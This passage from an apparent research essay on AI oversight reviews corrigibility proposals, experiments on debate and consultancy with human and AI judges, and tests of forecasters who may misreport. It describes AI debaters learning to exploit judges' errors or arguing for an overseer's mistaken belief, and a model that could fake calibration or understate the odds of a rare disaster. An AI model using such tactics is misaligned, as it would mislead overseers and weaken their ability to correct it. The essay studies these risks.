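The added code block is an example of richer feedback. One rating of code the reviewer understood was more useful than any number of further ratings of code whose vulnerabilities they missed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly wanted people to explain and demonstrate things and robots to ask questions. But richer feedback doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because explanations and answers are behaviour too. Lang and Forré avoid the problem by assuming that ratings follow the reviewer's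 values. If a perverse reviewer gave high ratings to whatever they disliked, their method would learn the opposite of what the reviewer wanted.

Assumptions can also replace some of the feedback. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a learner writes stories for a child called Alice, who may care about rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The learner needs her ratings of four suitable stories to work out how much she cares about each. If it assumes that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, three stories are enough, even though none of them is scary. But if Alice likes both, the learner will get her taste for scary stories wrong, and those three ratings will not reveal the error.

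Skalse and Abate make a similar point about restrictions on the reward function. If a person values only a single event, for instance, assuming the wrong discount rate does not change which behaviour is best. Such assumptions can make a question answerable, but developers need an independent reason to believe them.

Another response is to keep the AI somewhat uncertain about what people want. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot learns preferences with ordinary machine-learning methods, and its uncertainty comes from that learning. The paper reproduces the original reasons to defer, but notes that they weaken if the robot is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that uncertainty isn't enough. It proposes adding incomplete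 preferences, under which an AI may have no ranking between two options, and utilities that let one consideration outweigh any amount of another.

A prior that keeps some weight on severe mistakes is more useful than one that is vaguely unsure about everything. In the hotel table, a 1% chance of a small loss gave Rob almost no reason to defer. With a 1% chance of a loss averaging 2,500, and a gain averaging 50 otherwise, Rob would defer even if Alice's answers were misleading up to 34% of the time. However, the doubt also has to last. Enough data may remove a doubt that responds to what people do, but if the doubt doesn't respond, the AI can't learn anything from people's objections and loses its reason to defer.

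*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It therefore proposes several objectives in strict order of priority, with the safety objectives ahead of the task, and doesn't rely on uncertainty to make the agent defer. Like Carey's shutdown module, this would let people stop an AI that was certain but wrong about what people want, but they would still have to recognize when to stop it.

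## Can oversight methods correct a judge who starts out wrong?

People can stop a mistaken AI only if they recognize the mistake, and an overseer whose beliefs are wrong may approve the mistake. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, an oversight method for questions that a judge can't settle alone. Two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides, and the judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side is right. Developers can then use the verdicts to train the systems.

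Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues a single side and the judge can question it. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the side, so a judge who always defers to the consultant will be right half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it favours, so a judge who always defers will be as accurate as the AI. Debate can therefore beat the standard version much more easily than the open one.

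### What debate assumes about the judge

The case for debate rests on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, reading the transcript should usually raise a judge's odds on the true answer, but it may not raise them enough to change the verdict. Suppose the transcript multiplies those odds by 4, as a passed spot check did. A judge who gave the true answer a probability of 1/3 moves to 2/3 and decides correctly, but one who gave it 1/10 moves only to 0.31 and still decides wrongly. If developers train on the wrong verdict, they reward the debater who argued for the false answer.

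A strong prior can also change how the judge reads the arguments. The students in the death penalty experiment thought the study they agreed with was better conducted, and a judge may treat debaters the same way. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the ideal judge as someone with neutral priors who doesn't know which side the AI under evaluation favours. They doubt that real evaluators will often fit this description, since a person hired to check a powerful AI probably expects it to be competent.

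### Average gains in accuracy

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with opposed beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness", first on their own and then after three rounds with AI debaters or a consultant. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

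Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 points for sceptical judges. The paper's abstract reports 15.2 and 4.7 points for the two groups, which are debate's margins over consultancy. The mainstream margin is large mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. When a mainstream judge had the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer 60% of the time.

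As the calculation above would suggest, debate corrected wrong answers less often when judges had initially been confident in them. It corrected 61.5% of low-confidence errors but only 33.3% of high-confidence ones. Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of the high-confidence errors (41.9%), though this difference could easily be chance.

Judges were not randomly assigned to debate or consultancy. The 51 debate judges had all done consultancy first, and the researchers picked them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Judges with opposing views about the pandemic were about equally accurate before the debates, at 64.2% and 62.0%, so being sceptical did not make people much worse at judging these particular claims. The study is therefore weaker evidence about correcting a mistaken prior than its recruitment of opposed groups suggests.

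In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied the questions more closely to what judges already believed. They wrote a true and a false general statement about each of ten scientific and technological topics, then wrote pairs of specific statements along the same lines. For example, a person who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that in the 1970s the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight, when it actually banned such flights. Across five experiments, 507 people each read one debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in the debates, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

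Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Among 80 people who had a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates how much debate would help a typical group. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. Its starting score was also below the 50% that guessing would give. Still, debate changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, while consultancy did not.

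### Closer to the truth or to each other

An average gain in accuracy doesn't show that opposed judges have come to agree. In the COVID-19 study, two groups that were each right 63% of the time before the debates could have been wrong about different claims. If both groups judged the same claims, they could have disagreed on up to 74% of them before the debates and up to 60% afterwards. That maximum fell, but accuracy alone can't show whether the groups actually disagreed less.

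The 2026 experiment allows a more direct comparison, because the true general belief always pointed to the true specific answer. The gap in accuracy between people who started with the right general belief and those who started with the wrong one also measures how far apart their beliefs were. The researchers gave AI judges a right or wrong general belief by describing it in the judges' instructions. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose the true answer before and after a debate.

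| Judges | Wrong general belief | Right general belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0 → 44.4 | 61.7 → 70.2 | 41.7 → 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 → 20.2 | 97.0 → 100 | 93.4 → 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 → 26.8 | 89.9 → 95.0 | 72.2 → 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 → 7.6 | 99.0 → 100 | 92.9 → 92.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 78.3 → 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 69.7 → 93.9 |

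People with opposed beliefs moved closer together after the debate, mainly because those who started out wrong improved more. But they also had more room to improve, and neither group's change was statistically significant on its own. Most of those who started out wrong still chose the wrong answer.

The results for AI judges are more mixed than the paper's title implies. Debate significantly raised the overall accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 polarized sharply, as the same debates made it more accurate when its instructions gave it the right belief and less accurate when its instructions gave it the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern, but its changes could be due to chance.

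This polarization may not reflect how a model's own beliefs respond to argument. The instructions told each judge to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these two requests could be hard for a model to reconcile. Without an assigned belief, most of the larger models already gave the right answer at least 85% of the time, which left little room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

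Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges assigned beliefs, and got a very different result. They described the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human judges to GPT-4o and had it judge debates as that person. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. However, the model's verdicts matched those of the people described no more often with a persona (66.1%) than without one (67.9%). So the gain in accuracy probably didn't come from faithfully copying human priors.

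Small open-weight models were swayed by the order of the arguments. Gemma 3 4B, with no assigned belief, chose the true answer 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27.3% when it came second. An effect this large can outweigh what the debaters say.

Adding judges helps only if they don't share a mistake. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their majority votes. These were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after, but groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief reached only 41.7%. When people discussed a debate with one another, their confidence rose further but their accuracy didn't change. Panels of seven AI judges gained about six points from discussion when the judges were different models with different personas, but panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did not improve.

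### Related questions

A judge who has really changed their mind about supersonic aircraft should also answer related questions differently. To test this, the 2026 study had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, after the debate about US policy, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

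Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate seems to carry over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% accuracy on the question people had read about. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the confidence interval for the difference between 57.6% and 58.4% runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with both full carry-over and very little. People who had started with the wrong general belief went from 31.3% to 47.9%, while those who had started with the right one fell from 73.2% to 70.7%.

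For Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief, the movement away from agreement did carry over to related questions, where judges with the right belief rose from 88.9% to 96.5% and judges with the wrong belief fell from 14.6% to 5.6%. Neither the COVID-19 study nor the one by Recchia and colleagues tested related questions.

### Beliefs about the system under evaluation

A judge can also start out wrong about the AI's reliability. Recchia and colleagues told people that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" and measured how far they followed it. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, answered three of the four correctly. People stated a probability before and after talking to the model.

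After talking with the model, people were 71% accurate, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting its initial answer. On average, the conversation multiplied their odds on that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could partly tell the difference, but they still moved towards the model's mistakes. Some of this movement was reasonable, because if all you know is that a source is right three times in four, its answer to a two-way question should multiply your odds by 3.

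Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. This made them more cautious, and the conversation then multiplied their odds on the model's answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other participants. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant difference. But people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the cases in which an overseer is most useful. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

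The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also reached 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study.

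Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in a group that earned a \$15 bonus for each correct answer. Someone who weighed the evidence properly should, on average, become less confident in a false answer as they learn more. Recchia and colleagues attribute the opposite result to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. Another possible cause is that web pages that misled GPT-4 in training also misled the people checking it. The overseer would then count the same bad evidence twice, as the radiologists did with their X-rays.

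These results also make the gains from debate look less secure. In both studies where debate beat consultancy with human judges, the consultant argued for an assigned side. Recchia and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment is not such a test, because its consultant also argued for an assigned side.

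### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let the debaters choose their sides, unlike in the studies described so far. They used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked which side it wanted to defend.

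The models often abandoned their own view for the judge's. They seldom did so when the researchers gave no description of the judge, so the description was probably the cause. An AI could therefore argue for an overseer's mistaken belief simply because it expects that argument to succeed. This risk is greatest in open consultancy, where no one has to present the other side. Assigning AIs opposite sides stops them from choosing which view to defend, which may remove much of the risk. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges were about as accurate when the debaters knew the judges' beliefs (78.5%) as when they didn't (77.3%).

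All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues see as support for the premise that lying convincingly is hard. But the only judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it may have shared many of the debaters' opinions. If so, a debater arguing for its own view would often have been telling the judge something it already believed. This explanation fits the judge's tendency to pick the same side of a question, which it did in about 85% of debates, no matter which models were arguing. It also fits a separate comparison of individual arguments, in which GPT-5, without knowing who had written them, rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

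When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second in each round won significantly more often in nearly every pairing, so the debaters in the 2026 experiment wrote at the same time. None of the questions in the 2025 study had an agreed answer, so it can't show whether any of these effects made the judge less accurate.

Training could make debaters better at exploiting a judge. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, this raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. None of the four studies described here trained its debaters to win.

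### Testing an expert who may misreport

When a model's claims are forecasts, an overseer can compare them with what happens instead of relying on anyone's arguments. But the model may make whatever forecasts are most likely to pass the test. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows when such a test can succeed, a result that depends on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

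In their setting, a tester called Alice wants to know whether an expert called Bob understands a process that produces an endless log of passes and fails. Alice announces a test, and Bob then announces an opinion, which gives a probability for every event the log could settle. For each opinion, the test lists the finite logs that would count against it. A real expert who states their true opinion should expect to pass with a probability of, say, 95%. Bob can manipulate the test if, knowing nothing about the process, he can choose an opinion at random in a way that will probably pass whatever the log turns out to be.

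If Bob is honest, Alice can test any opinion he states by picking an event he considers very unlikely and seeing whether it happens. If he may be bluffing, she can test him only if she limits the opinions he may state. A fair test that Bob can't manipulate exists if his opinion must have what Pomatto and colleagues call the Blackwell–Dubins property, which means that it would merge with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. If he may state any opinion that satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, he can manipulate every fair test.

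The proof of the positive result describes a test. Alice picks one log, such as one in which every check passes. For each opinion, she finds the shortest run of passes that has a probability below 5% under that opinion. She rejects the opinion if the real log starts with that run. If Bob says that checks pass independently with probability 0.5, he fails after 5 straight passes. If he says 0.8, it takes 14, and if he says 0.99, it takes 299. A real expert always thinks his chance of failing is below 5%. But if Bob knows nothing and picks one of these three opinions at random, he will fail whichever he picks if the log starts with 299 passes.

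The negative result comes from treating the test as a game in which nature chooses the true probabilities and Bob chooses what opinion to state. If Bob knew nature's choice, he could state it and pass with a probability of at least 95%. A minimax theorem from game theory then implies that, even without knowing it, he can use a single random method of choosing an opinion that passes with a probability of almost 95% whatever nature chooses. The theorem requires nature to have a wide enough range of choices. Nature has that range if opinions can violate countable additivity, which the merging theorems assume but Savage's axioms don't include.

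One of the paper's examples of such an opinion can be retold with software that depends on a certificate. Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that the certificate will expire one day, after which every check will fail, but he gives each particular date a probability of zero. He never expected the certificate to expire by any given date, so a log that shows it still working is no evidence against expiry, however long the log is. Another party who is certain that the certificate will never expire will disagree with Bob forever about whether the checks will keep passing, even though Bob thinks that party could be right. Bob's opinion includes a claim that no finite log can help settle. Pomatto and colleagues show that an opinion has the Blackwell–Dubins property only if finite stretches of the log can approximate every event it covers. This is why opinions that merge can also be tested.

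Pomatto and colleagues don't discuss AI, so applying their work to a model that may misreport is an inference, though a partly encouraging one. Every opinion that obeys countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability theory, has the Blackwell–Dubins property. A network with fixed weights that gives a probability for the next check after any possible log in effect defines such an opinion. An overseer who saved a copy of the network before the log began could therefore run a test that a bluffing model can't be sure of passing.

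This guarantees little in practice, because a test that Bob can't manipulate may still let him pass on most logs. In the test above, he passes as soon as one early check fails. For countably additive opinions, other researchers have built tests that an ignorant expert fails on all but a topologically small set of logs. But as in Belot's dispute with the Bayesians, a set can be small in that sense and still very probable. The expert must also commit to an opinion in advance. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can stay calibrated in the long run by choosing each forecast partly at random as the results come in. A good calibration record is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge if a model might be trying to produce one.

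The theorem also concerns experts who pretend to know more than they do, but an overseer may worry more about a model that has accurate odds but deliberately misreports one of them. Such a model could report its true forecast for every ordinary check and understate only the chance of a rare disaster that its track record doesn't yet cover.
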